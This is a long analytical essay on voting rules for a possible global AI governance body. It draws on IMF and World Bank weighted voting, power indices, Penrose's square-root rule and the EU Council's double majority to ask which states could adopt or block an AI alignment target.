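Every member has a seat on the IMF's Board of Governors, which holds all the IMF's powers but normally meets once a year. It delegates most decisions to an Executive Board, which has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF. The largest members each elect their own director, and the others form groups that each elect one.

A director must cast the votes of every country in the group as a single block. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) shows one director casting the votes of a group that included Belgium, Israel, Bulgaria, Georgia and Luxembourg. If Georgia disagreed with the director's position, its votes still counted in favour of that position.

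Groups also make some members more powerful. In 1999, by Leech's figures, Italy had 3.3% of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. Italy held more than three-quarters of the group's votes, so the other members together could not have outvoted it. Canada, Brazil, India, Argentina and Switzerland also held majorities in their groups. Leech and Leech (2012), in *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, treated the system as two rounds of voting, one inside each group and one on the Board. They found that it gives disproportionate power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, and in effect disenfranchises many other countries. This calculation assumes that groups vote internally, which the IMF's rules do not require. The Scandinavian group, for example, chooses its director by rotation.

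A small state may not mind much how its group's director votes on a loan to a third country. It would probably mind more about a vote on an AI constitution's clause on religion or political speech. A global AI body that wanted a small board could let directors split their votes to reflect the different positions in their groups, while keeping the voting weights the same.

### The World Bank's lending arms

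The World Bank Group has four arms that lend, invest or insure, each with its own shareholders and voting rules. In the main arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), a member has one vote for each share of capital it holds, plus basic votes, which make up 5.55% of the total according to the World Bank's *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power*. The table uses the World Bank's latest figures for the American share and Forethought's summary of the special majorities.

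| Arm | What it does | US share of votes | Main special majorities | What the US can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD | Lends to middle-income countries | 16.05% (April 2026) | 85% for amendments, 75% for capital increases | Amendments |
| International Finance Corporation (IFC) | Invests in private companies | 16.96% (April 2026) | 85% for amendments and capital increases, 75% for issuing shares | Amendments and capital increases |
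| International Development Association (IDA) | Gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries | 9.56% (December 2025) | 80% for amendments, two-thirds for larger subscriptions | Nothing |
| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) | Insures foreign investors against political and other non-commercial risks | 14.81% (June 2025) | Two-thirds of votes with 55% of shares for amendments | Nothing |

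The same government can therefore have a veto in one arm of the World Bank Group and not in another. MIGA departs furthest from weighting votes by money alone, because it adds parity votes that give rich and developing countries equal totals. A global AI body could likewise use one set of weights for votes on its budget and another for votes on the alignment target.

China's share at the World Bank is around 6%, less than half of what the Bank's own formula indicates, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard as *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. Vestergaard and Wade find that India and Indonesia are also underrepresented for the size of their economies. Shares can therefore reflect an earlier world economy even under a rule meant to follow economic weight.

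### What Leech found about power at the IMF

A member's voting power can differ from its share of the votes, as the Luxembourg case showed. Leech calculated Penrose-Banzhaf indices for the IMF's 178 members in 1999. There are more than 10^53 coalitions to consider for each member, too many to list, so he used an algorithm that treats the eight largest members separately from the other 170. Petróczy repeated the calculation with the 2025 votes and a different method. The table gives the rescaled figures.

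| Member | Votes, 1999 | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Votes, 2025 | Power at 50% | Power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55% | 25.40% | 3.57% | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% |
| Japan | 6.30% | 5.55% | 3.57% | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% |
| China | 2.22% | 2.02% | 2.70% | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.91% |

Under a simple majority rule, the United States has about 1.4 times as much power as its share of the votes. If members vote independently, the smaller members' votes largely cancel out, and the American block is usually bigger than the remaining margin. Under an 85% majority rule, the United States has almost exactly the same power as Japan, as measured by the index.

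Leech also calculated the two measures described earlier, the power to block and the power to pass, for different thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of possible votes in which a proposal passes | US power to block | US power to pass | Japan's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% |
| 70% | 3% | 99.99% | 3% | 79% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

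He concluded that the 85% threshold harms both the IMF and the United States, because it makes decisions very hard to reach and leaves the United States with a veto but hardly any power to get its own proposals through. He recommended simple majorities for all decisions. He also calculated that, for its power to match its 17.55% share, the United States would need 14% of the votes under a simple majority and almost 70% under the 85% rule.

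The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods, had made the same objection without the mathematics. In 1943 he told the House of Lords that a four-fifths rule would let small groups block the United States too. For example, gold-producing countries might stop it from raising the gold value of the dollar when it had good reason to. He lost because the American negotiators wanted a veto of their own more than they feared other countries having one.

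The direction of Leech's results is convincing, but the size of the numbers at 85% is not, because they rest on the coin-toss assumption. Under that assumption, a proposal would reach 85% about once in 80,000 votes. In practice, the IMF's governors approved a very large creation of SDRs in 2021, which needed 85%, and have approved several quota increases. The assumption also exaggerates Japan's power to block. If members toss coins, nearly every proposal that reaches 85% only just does so, and losing any large member would defeat it. In a real vote with near-unanimous support, a no vote from Japan would not defeat the proposal, but one from the United States would. The index obscures the fact that only the United States has a veto, which is the difference that matters most to a government.

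Petróczy proposes keeping the weights and changing the threshold, arguing that weights are harder to renegotiate. Votes and power match most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on the measure. At 58%, the United States would have 16.9% of the power, almost exactly its share of the votes. Under the coin-toss assumption, about 26% of proposals would pass, compared with half under a simple majority.

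These calculations all cover yes-or-no votes. Petróczy also describes work by Mayer and Napel, who simulated how the Executive Board might choose a managing director from three candidates. The United States did best when the candidate with the most votes simply won, while other directors did better with a run-off or with candidates compared in pairs. The voting method would also affect members' influence if a global AI body had to choose between several drafts of an alignment target, and a treaty that specified only the weights and a threshold would leave that method undecided.

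### Who could decide on AI values

If a global AI body used the IMF's current vote shares, 13 rich countries could adopt an alignment target by simple majority against the wishes of the other 178 members. They are the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada) plus Spain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia, Belgium and Switzerland. Together they have 50.5% of the votes and about 12% of the world's population. If adopting a target took 85% of the votes, the United States could block it alone. The General Assembly's vote on the AI panel, which the United States opposed, would have failed under that rule.

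The result changes if votes follow GDP directly. At purchasing power parity, the United States had 14.83% of world GDP and China 19.61% in 2025, according to *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the Bulgarian commentary site Pogled.info. At market exchange rates, the IMF estimates their shares at roughly 26% and 17%. With an 85% threshold, China would have a veto on both measures, while the United States would have one at market rates and narrowly miss it at purchasing power parity. Both countries would have a veto under the IMF's blend of the two measures.

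Votes weighted by computing capacity would be far more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The estimate comes from a sample that covers only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be noticeably different.

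| Votes follow | US share | China's share | Veto at 70% | Veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF votes (2025) | 16.5% | 6.1% | Nobody | United States |
| GDP, market exchange rates | about 26% | about 17% | Nobody | United States and China |
| GDP, purchasing power parity | 14.8% | 19.6% | Nobody | China |
| AI supercomputers (March 2025) | about 75% | about 15% | United States | United States, and China if its share is above 15% |

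With 75% of the votes, the United States could also pass any decision that needs a simple majority or 70% on its own, so the other members' votes would matter only for decisions that need 85%. Whether China could block those alone depends on how its share was rounded. If it had exactly 15%, everyone else would have exactly 85%, just enough to pass a proposal without it.

Adding basic votes on the IMF's scale would reduce the American share to about 71% and China's to about 14%. This would remove China's formal veto, although basic votes are supposed to help members with little weight. The United States would still need nearly all of the remaining votes to reach 85% without China, so China could probably block a decision by persuading a few small states to join it.

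Computing capacity is also harder to measure than a quota, which is a sum of money that the IMF has received. An American company's data centre in the Gulf might count for the host country or for the United States, depending on whether the body assigns capacity by location or ownership. The body would have to decide whether to include chips that run finished models as well as those that train new ones, and it would need figures that companies treat as confidential.

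### The case for money weights, and the limits of a lender's logic

The best argument for weighting votes by money is that an organisation needs the consent of those who could ruin it by leaving. Petróczy summarises a model by Blomberg and Broz that treats the IMF as insurance, with rich countries paying in and poor countries drawing out. Rich countries contribute more willingly if their contributions give them control. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) puts the American financial commitment at over $180 billion, and reports that the United States withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, where it has a veto and a good deal of informal influence.

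The few governments with legal power over the leading AI companies could refuse to enforce the alignment target, or leave, if other states outvoted them. The body would then be in the same position as WAICO. Forethought adds that smaller rich countries also accept weighted voting. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes are weighted by contributions, although they hold only about 3% and 1% of the votes.

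But this argument supports a veto for a few states better than it supports weighted votes for everyone. It does not justify giving Belgium more votes than Indonesia, as the IMF does, since neither could wreck an agreement on AI by leaving. And while a veto protects a government from decisions it dislikes, it does not oblige the government to act on those it accepts.

The lender's argument for weighted votes is even weaker when the weights depend on computing capacity. A government that wants more votes at the IMF has to pay for them, and any change in quotas needs approval from members holding 85% of the votes. Computing capacity belongs mostly to companies that build it for profit, so their governments would gain votes without giving anything up. Such a rule would also give more votes to the states that build fastest, which is awkward for a body that might want to slow construction.

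The case for tying votes to money also depends on who bears the losses. The members who provided the money bear most of the loss when an IMF loan goes bad, but the people who use AI systems would bear the harm if a clause in an AI constitution turned out badly. India has nearly 18% of the world's population but 2.6% of the IMF's votes, and its people would live with the clause as much as Americans would. According to Forethought, the IMF's borrowers make a similar complaint about loan conditions, so weighting votes by money is disputed even at the IMF.

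Forethought is unsure whether the model would carry over, because states may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute a lot of money. A jointly funded AI project would probably meet the second condition, but a body that only wrote rules might not. An older study by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, which Forethought summarises, found that organisations with weighted voting often work by consensus. He attributed this to narrow functions that threaten no member and to objective criteria for decisions. The IMF can check whether a country has repaid a loan, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI system should discuss a banned political party.

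In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in international organisations in general, but some still supported it in development banks and commodity agreements. Similarly, they might accept votes weighted by money for an AI body's testing budget, where the largest contributors have a fair claim to decide how much to spend, but reject them for the alignment target.

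## Weighting votes by the square root of population: Penrose's rule

If the people who use AI systems bear the harm from a bad clause in an AI constitution, population looks like a better basis for votes than money. The simplest way to use population is to give each state votes in proportion to it. Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that this would give the citizens of large states too much influence. He proposed making a state's voting power proportional to the square root of its population, so that a state with 100 times as many people as another has 10 times as much power.

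According to Machover, Penrose designed the rule for the General Assembly of the new United Nations and hoped, as many people did at the time, that the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government. His working papers, listed in Wellcome Collection's *Statistics of Elections*, include a typescript called "Equitable voting in the United Nations". The Cold War ended those hopes, and the rule fell into obscurity. A global AI body would be closer to what Penrose imagined than the General Assembly is now, because its decisions would affect individuals directly through the AI systems they use.

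### From one voter to one state

Take a country with an odd number of voters, N, where a simple majority decides. One person's vote changes the result only if the other N − 1 voters split evenly. Suppose that each of them votes by tossing a fair coin. In a country of three voters, the other two can vote in four ways, and two of those are even splits, so the third voter decides half of the time. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, of which six are even splits, or 37.5%. For any odd N, the formula is

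chance of deciding = (N − 1)! ÷ ( [((N − 1)/2)!]² × 2^(N−1) )

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, apply a standard approximation for the factorials in large countries, which gives

chance of deciding ≈ √(2 ÷ πN) ≈ 0.8 ÷ √N

A voter in a country with 1 million voters therefore decides about one national vote in 1,250, and a voter in a country with 100 million decides about one in 12,500. The electorate is 100 times larger, but the chance of deciding the vote is only 10 times smaller, because coin tosses rarely stray far from an even split. With 100 million tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is about 8,000.

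The government then casts the country's vote in the international body. A citizen's influence there is the chance of deciding the national vote multiplied by the chance that the country's vote decides the result. The first chance shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the country's population. If the second, the country's voting power, grows as √N, the two effects cancel, and a citizen of Luxembourg has the same influence as a citizen of India.

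Another argument leads to the same weights. A government can't split its vote, so it votes yes for the whole country even if 49% of its people are opposed. Each opponent cancels out one supporter, so on balance the government represents only the margin between the two sides. If each voter decides by coin toss, this margin averages about 0.8 × √N, or 800 people in a country of 1 million and 8,000 in a country of 100 million.

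Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate this with seven states that have 100 million people between them. One has 49 million, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. A proposal has the support of 25 million people in the largest state, two-thirds of the people in the smallest three and a quarter of those in the other three. Only 39% of the whole population is in favour, but the governments voting yes represent 52 million people, so the proposal passes if votes are proportional to population. If votes are proportional to the square root of population, the states have 7, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the yes side loses with 10 out of 22.

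In other cases, votes in proportion to population represent people better. Suppose everyone in the largest state and two-thirds of people in two of the smallest support the proposal, while the other four states are 51% against. About 74% of people are in favour. The proposal passes by 51 million to 49 million if votes follow population, but fails under the square-root rule with 9 of 22 votes. Which weights represent people better depends on how united each country is, and in Penrose's coin-toss model countries are almost always closely divided.

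### A body of four states

Giving states votes in proportion to the square root of their population doesn't guarantee them power in the same proportion. For example, a body might have four members, North with 90 million people, East and West with 40 million each, and South with 10 million. The square roots of their populations are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 : 1, so North gets three votes, East and West get two each, and South gets one. That makes eight votes in total, and a simple majority is five.

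Seven coalitions have at least five votes: North and East; North and West; North, East and West; North, East and South; North, West and South; East, West and South; and all four. North is decisive in five of them, East and West in three each, and South in one, the coalition with East and West.

| Votes needed, of 8 | North's share of power | East's and West's, each | South's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.7% | 25% | 8.3% |
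| 6 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| *Share of votes* | *37.5%* | *25%* | *12.5%* |

Five votes is the best of these thresholds, but the match is still rough. If everyone voted, a citizen of North would decide about one proposal in 19,000, a citizen of East one in 21,000 and a citizen of South one in 32,000. Weighting by population would be much less equal. If the members had 9, 4, 4 and 1 votes and decided by simple majority, North would need only one partner and would have 70% of the power with half of the people. Each of its citizens would have almost five times as much influence as a citizen of East.

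In very small bodies, tiny changes to the weights can also have large effects. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, works through a different set of four countries. With weights written to four decimal places, the best threshold is just under 55%. Rounding the weights to three decimal places moves it to between 65% and 70% and roughly doubles the smallest achievable mismatch between votes and power. A global AI body that came into force with a handful of members, as WAICO could, would not be able to apply Penrose's rule accurately until more states joined.

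### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Larger bodies can match each state's power to its votes very closely by choosing the right threshold. In 2004 two researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed a system for the EU Council that journalists named the Jagiellonian Compromise. It gives each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, and a proposal passes if the yes side's share of the votes exceeds a calculated threshold. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2006) shows that the ratio of power to votes changes with the threshold for each of the 25 states then in the EU, but the curves for all 25 cross at almost the same point, 62%. At that threshold, each state's share of the power is practically equal to its share of the votes.

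A formula gives the threshold approximately for any body with enough members:

threshold = ½ × [1 + √(N₁ + N₂ + … ) ÷ (√N₁ + √N₂ + … )]

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the members' populations.

The formula works because two effects on a large state's power cancel. A state is decisive when the other members' yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than the state's own weight. When members vote by coin toss, the others' total varies less if the state left out is a large one. If the threshold is close to 50%, this steadier total is more likely to fall just short of it, so the large state has more power than its share of the votes, as the United States does at the IMF when a simple majority decides. If the threshold is far above 50%, the steadier total is less likely to get close to it, so the large state has less power than its share. The formula sets the threshold one standard deviation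 above half, where the standard deviation is the typical distance between the yes side's share and 50% when members toss coins. At that threshold, the steadier total makes almost no difference to the large state's power.

The threshold also determines how often proposals pass if members vote by coin toss. In a large body, about 15.9% would pass, and this share stays about the same as more members join.

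In the 2006 calculation for an EU of 27 states, the threshold is 61.4%, and Germany has 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power. Kurth checked all 134 million possible coalitions and found that the best threshold is 61.4966%, at which every state's power is within about 0.15% of what Penrose's rule requires. If each state voted by coin toss, about 16.4% of proposals would pass, compared with 2% under the rule the EU had then and 12.8% under the double majority that replaced it.

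The threshold falls as members join. Życzkowski and Słomczyński averaged the formula over randomly generated populations and got a version that needs only the number of members, M:

threshold ≈ ½ + 1 ÷ √(πM)

| Members | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67.8% |
| 27 | 60.9% |
| 50 | 58.0% |
| 100 | 55.6% |
| 193 | 54.1% |

The formula fails in very small bodies. For the four invented states, the population-based version gives a threshold of 76.5%, which in practice requires seven of the eight votes and leaves South with no power.

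Kurth's best threshold changes every year with the population figures, but Machover points out that in an EU of 27, any threshold between about 55% and 69% gives almost the same distribution of power. He advises supporters of the rule not to insist on one exact number, since governments will want to consider other things when they set the threshold, such as how easily proposals should pass.

### The shares in a body of all UN members

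The table applies the rule to all 193 UN members, using the UN Population Division's projections for 2025. The shares are rounded.

| State | Population | Share of members' population | Share of square-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 million | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| China | 1,416 million | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| United States | 347 million | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Vietnam | 102 million | 1.2% | 1.2% |
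| Netherlands | 18 million | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 million | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

With square-root weights, Vietnam's share of the votes would be close to its share of the population. The 16 or so states with more than about 98 million people would have a smaller share of the votes than of the population, and all the others would have a larger one. The Netherlands would have about the same share as under the General Assembly's system of one state, one vote, and smaller states would have less than they do there. India, with about 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, would have about 390 times as many votes.

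With these populations, the longer formula gives a threshold of 55.5%. A blocking group would need 44.5% of the votes, so no state comes near a veto. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and all 27 EU members together would have about 16%. They could not block an alignment target they all opposed, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in these countries. Brazil, India and China have 38% of the members' population but would have 11% of the votes. At the extreme, states with just under a quarter of the population could pass a decision, compared with about 3.5% under a simple majority in the General Assembly.

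Many treaties require a two-thirds majority for important decisions, but that threshold would give the largest states less power than Penrose's rule intends. In a rough calculation that treats votes as coin tosses, a 55.5% threshold gives India almost exactly the power the rule requires. At two-thirds, India's power relative to a very small state's would be little more than half of what the rule intends.

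The rule also rewards countries for being divided into several states. A country that split into four equal parts would double its total votes. The EU's 27 members would have about 11% of the votes, more than India and China combined, though they have less than a sixth as many people. If they joined as a single member, they would have less than 3%. If they stayed separate members but the treaty let the EU cast all their votes as a block, EU citizens would have far more influence than Indians.

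### Voters who influence each other

The assumption that citizens vote like independent coin tosses is the weakest part of the derivation, as earlier evidence from elections suggested. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch drops this assumption and looks for the weights that keep the council's result as close as possible to that of a popular vote across all the states. He finds that each state's weight should be proportional to the expected margin between the two sides of its population. If citizens vote independently, this margin grows with √N, and Penrose's rule follows.

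In one of Kirsch's models, a country has a "common belief" about each proposal, which makes everyone more likely to vote one way. This belief might come from a church, a political ideology or a strong tradition. If its typical strength is the same in large and small countries, weights should be proportional to population, even if the belief is weak. For example, if it produces an average margin of 1% of the electorate, that is about 1 million people in a country with 100 million voters, compared with the 8,000 expected if everyone voted by coin toss. In a country with 1 million voters, it is about 10,000, compared with 800. Almost all of the margin comes from the common belief, so margins rise nearly in proportion to population.

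If the common belief is weaker in larger countries, perhaps because their populations are more varied, the right weight is the population raised to some power between ½ and 1. Kirsch notes that the election data of Gelman and colleagues suggest such a pattern. Their exponent of −0.16 for margins as a share of the vote becomes 0.84 for margins counted in votes, so on Kirsch's argument weights should be proportional to population raised to the power 0.84. India would then have 3.3 times as many votes as the United States, compared with 2.1 times under the square-root rule and 4.2 times if votes were proportional to population.

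In Kirsch's other model, there is no outside influence, but each voter tends to agree with the majority. The square-root rule still holds while this tendency is weak, but above a critical strength the correct weights become proportional to population, much as a magnet's particles line up when they interact strongly enough. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) use models of this kind to calculate the democracy deficit, their term for the average gap between a council's decisions and the public's.

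Życzkowski and Słomczyński object that these influences are hard to build into a voting system because they vary by issue and over time. Kurth adds that if weights came from election results, citizens could change the future weight of their votes by voting differently. This is a good reason not to calculate a separate weight for each country from its own elections, but it doesn't favour the power ½ over 0.84, because a treaty could apply either power to every country's population. Kurth also suggests that European elections may be closer than American ones, since every EU government had changed after a general election in the previous decade, but the European elections that Gelman and colleagues studied do not support this.

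The strength of shared beliefs within a country would probably vary a great deal between clauses on AI values. Kirsch gives the example of a strongly Catholic country, whose citizens may think alike about abortion but not about speed limits. An AI constitution would cover subjects like abortion, religion and political speech, where weights closer to population seem fairer. A clause about how an AI system should report its own errors might divide every country roughly in half. A body with one set of weights would have to use it for both kinds of clause.

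### Choices with more than two options

Penrose's argument covers only yes-or-no votes, but governments usually negotiate over degrees. They might argue about how readily an AI system should refuse medical questions, with many possible positions between always and never. *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2006) simulates such choices. Each citizen has a randomly drawn preferred point on a line from 0 to 1. Each state's representative takes the position of the state's median voter, who has equal numbers of people on either side. The body then adopts the position of the representative whose votes bring the total past 50%, counting from one end of the line.

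One simulation study gave each state votes equal to its population raised to a power between 0 and 1, and ran 10 million simulated decisions for each power. It looked for the power that came closest to giving every citizen an equal chance of being the median voter in the state that determined the outcome. With states of between 0.5 and 99.5 million people, the best power was between 0.48 and 0.5 in every run with at least 15 states. The square root also came out best for the populations of the 25 EU members and for the US Electoral College. Results were less stable with 10 states, with states of nearly equal size, and with mostly small states and one or two large ones. In several of those cases giving every state equal votes did best, but the best power moved towards 0.5 as the number of states grew.

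Weights that rise more slowly than population can still treat citizens equally in this model. A citizen of a state with N people has a 1/N chance of being its median voter, so for citizens to have equal influence, a state with four times as many people must determine the outcome four times as often. It needs less than four times the weight to do so, because the median of a larger random group tends to be closer to the middle of overall opinion, and representatives near the middle determine the outcome more often.

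This is good evidence that the square-root rule does not depend on yes-or-no votes. But it still depends on voters being independent, and on citizens' preferences coming from the same distribution in every country. If public opinion about political speech in one large country is far from the world's average, its median voter will not be near the middle, and the country loses the advantage that the simulation gives it. Maaser and Napel acknowledge that if preferences are drawn for whole states, there is again an argument for proportional weights. They also assume a 50% threshold. At the 72.2% threshold then used in the EU, they find that the large states determined the outcome less often than equal treatment of citizens required.

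### Governments that do not follow a majority

Penrose's derivation assumes that a government votes as most of its citizens want. Kirsch concedes in a footnote that this "may be a little naive in practice". Even in a democracy, people choose a government mainly for its positions on taxes, health or war, and few would change their vote because of a clause in an AI constitution.

The problem is more basic for a state without competitive elections, such as China. Its citizens have effectively no chance of deciding a national vote on who governs, and because their influence in the global body is that chance multiplied by the state's weight, no weight would give them equal influence. The body could still use the square root of their population, on the grounds that they matter as much as anyone else, but their government would then control the votes more fully than the rule is meant to allow. It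 could also give such governments fewer votes, but someone would have to judge which elections are competitive, and those governments would probably not join.

Kirsch's model makes the difficulty worse. He notes that one person's control of the media could create a common belief just as a church might. Since a stronger common belief produces wider margins, a government that controlled the news would appear to deserve more votes than one whose citizens argued freely. If the body based weights on measured opinion, governments would have a reason to make their citizens' opinions more uniform. Weights based only on the square root of population would not create this incentive.

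### Sweden, Poland and the EU

The rule has come closest to adoption by governments in the EU. In the discussions before the Nice summit in December 2000, Sweden proposed weights roughly proportional to the square root of population. According to Machover, Sweden wanted a convenient way to continue the EU's practice of giving larger states more votes, but fewer than in proportion to their size, and was not trying to apply Penrose's rule. Its proposed threshold of 71.57% was too high for votes and power to match closely. Few governments supported the plan.

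Poland campaigned for the Jagiellonian Compromise in 2007, when governments were negotiating a replacement for the failed EU Constitution. It found little support at the June summit in Brussels, and the other governments kept the double majority of states and population that they had already agreed for the Constitution.

Self-interest alone does not explain Poland's isolation, since on Słomczyński and Życzkowski's figures 16 of the 27 members, from Spain down to Ireland, would have had more power under the Compromise than under the double majority. But their gains would have been small, at most 0.7 percentage points, while Germany's share of the power would have fallen from 11.9% to 9.5%. The four largest states also wanted to be able to block proposals together, and Machover calculates that this would have needed a threshold of about 67%. Changing an EU treaty takes every member's agreement,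 so any one of the losers could have stopped the change even if all 16 winners had backed it.

Machover, who supports the rule, thinks its obscurity was another obstacle. The reason for using a square root is hard to explain, and justifying the 61.5% threshold takes mathematics that very few officials know. Poland's own position can't have helped, since it was defending a share of the votes that other governments thought too large. It had 27 votes under the Nice treaty, only two fewer than Germany, which had more than twice as many people.

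No intergovernmental organisation appears to use Penrose's rule today. According to Maaser and Napel, the weights in the Nice treaty came close to it, except those for Germany, Spain and Poland. But the EU combined them with a much higher threshold and has since abandoned them. In 2006 Słomczyński and Życzkowski listed five organisations that had used square-root voting: the Canadian Geoscience Council, the World Federalist Movement, and international associations for operational research, genetics and mycology. None of the five is made up of governments, so their experience is weak evidence that states would accept the rule for binding decisions.

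## Requiring a majority of states and of population: the EU Council

In 2007, EU governments rejected Poland's square-root proposal and signed the Lisbon Treaty, which included a double majority rule based on states and population. About 80% of EU legislation now passes under this rule, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. This legislation includes binding law on what AI systems may do, which no vote at the UN or the IMF has produced.

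### Counting states and people

A qualified majority requires at least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of the 27, and those states must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. For 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the total population at 452,162,974 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933.

| State or group | Population in 2026 (millions) | Share |
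|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.5 | 18.47% |
| France | 68.6 | 15.18% |
| Italy | 59.6 | 13.19% |
| Spain | 49.1 | 10.86% |
| Poland | 37.5 | 8.29% |
| Romania and the Netherlands | 37.2 | 8.23% |
| Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden, Greece, Hungary and Austria | 73.3 | 16.21% |
| The 13 smallest, from Bulgaria to Malta | 43.3 | 9.58% |

The five largest states have 66.0% of the population, 4.4 million people more than the population threshold requires, but they still need the votes of ten other states. Malta, with 0.13% of the population, decides the result twice in the coalitions below.

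| States voting yes | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest and the ten smallest | 15 | 71.6% | Passes |
| The same, without Malta | 14 | 71.4% | Fails |
| Everyone except Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Fails |
| Everyone except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes |

The second coalition fails because it is one state short, and the third because it has too few people. The last one also falls well below 65% of the population, but it passes because only three states oppose it. Under the treaty, a group needs at least four states to block a proposal on population.

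Any 13 states can block a proposal, even the 13 smallest, which have less than 10% of the EU's population. Four or more states can also block one if together they have more than 35% of the population.

An abstention counts as a vote against, unlike in the UN General Assembly, so a government can help to block a proposal without openly opposing it. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, gives the example of Germany's unexpected abstention in 2024 on a law about companies' responsibility for their supply chains. On the few subjects that require unanimity, such as foreign policy and tax, an abstention does not stop a decision (Council of the EU, *How does the Council vote?*), so a government can let through a text that it does not want to endorse.

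A group too small to block a decision can still delay it. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents can have a decision postponed if they reach 55% of what a blocking minority would need, and the Council must then look for a solution that meets their objections "within a reasonable time". On the 2026 figures, the threshold is eight states or about 19.25% of the population. Germany falls just short on its own but would reach it with Croatia. Postponement does not change the number of votes needed, so a majority willing to wait can still win.

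For some subjects, including criminal justice and social security, a single government can also use an "emergency brake", which suspends the procedure and sends the proposal to the heads of state and government. A global AI body could adopt a similar rule for clauses on religion or political speech, but it would have to define those subjects tightly, since a government could claim that almost any clause of an AI constitution touches on them.

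The 55% threshold also depends on who wrote the proposal. Most proposals come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose members are supposed to act for the EU as a whole. When a proposal comes from elsewhere, the Council usually needs 72% of the states, or 20 of the 27, and the population threshold stays at 65%. A global AI body whose member governments drafted their own texts would be closer to the second case.

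### Why the EU counts both

From 1958 to 2014 each government had a fixed number of votes. Ehin describes how every enlargement, however small, meant a new negotiation over the weights and a change to the treaties, and how the total grew from 17 votes to 352. The large states' share of the votes fell further behind their share of the population. In 2001 the Treaty of Nice added a 62% population check to compensate them, but it applied only if a member asked for it.

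Germany then pressed for a double majority, arguing that the EU is a union of equal states and also of equal citizens. It stood to gain from this rule because it has the most citizens. Governments negotiated the reforms from 1995 to 2007, and the reluctant ones agreed only after the others postponed the new rule until November 2014.

The state count protects the 22 smaller members from the five largest, which could otherwise pass any law by themselves. The population count protects the large members, because without it the 15 least populous states could pass a law while representing 13.7% of the EU's people. The four-state condition stops three large governments from using the population count to block a law by themselves.

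Unlike assigned voting weights, a double majority doesn't require anyone to decide how many votes a new member deserves, because the member counts as one state with its own population. That would suit a global AI body that started with a few dozen members and hoped to add many more.

The population count is less democratic than it sounds, though, because it counts a country's dissenters as supporting their government's vote. This problem led Penrose to propose square-root voting weights. Życzkowski and Słomczyński remark that the double majority would work perfectly if all the voters in each country agreed on every issue.

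### Who gains and who loses

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) gives both power indices for all 27 members, calculated from 2023 population data. The last column of the table shows each state's share under the square-root rule, calculated from the same populations. Under that rule, a state's share of the votes is close to its share of the power.

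| State | Population | Penrose-Banzhaf (rescaled) | Shapley-Shubik | Share under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 12.21% | 18.14% | 10.1% |
| France | 15.18% | 10.08% | 13.60% | 9.0% |
| Spain | 10.72% | 7.69% | 9.27% | 7.6% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.21% | 6.64% | 6.6% |
| Netherlands | 3.97% | 3.79% | 3.60% | 4.6% |
| Sweden | 2.35% | 2.93% | 2.43% | 3.6% |
| Ireland | 1.16% | 2.30% | 1.59% | 2.5% |
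| Croatia | 0.86% | 2.14% | 1.37% | 2.1% |
| Luxembourg | 0.15% | 1.75% | 0.85% | 0.9% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 1.74% | 0.83% | 0.8% |

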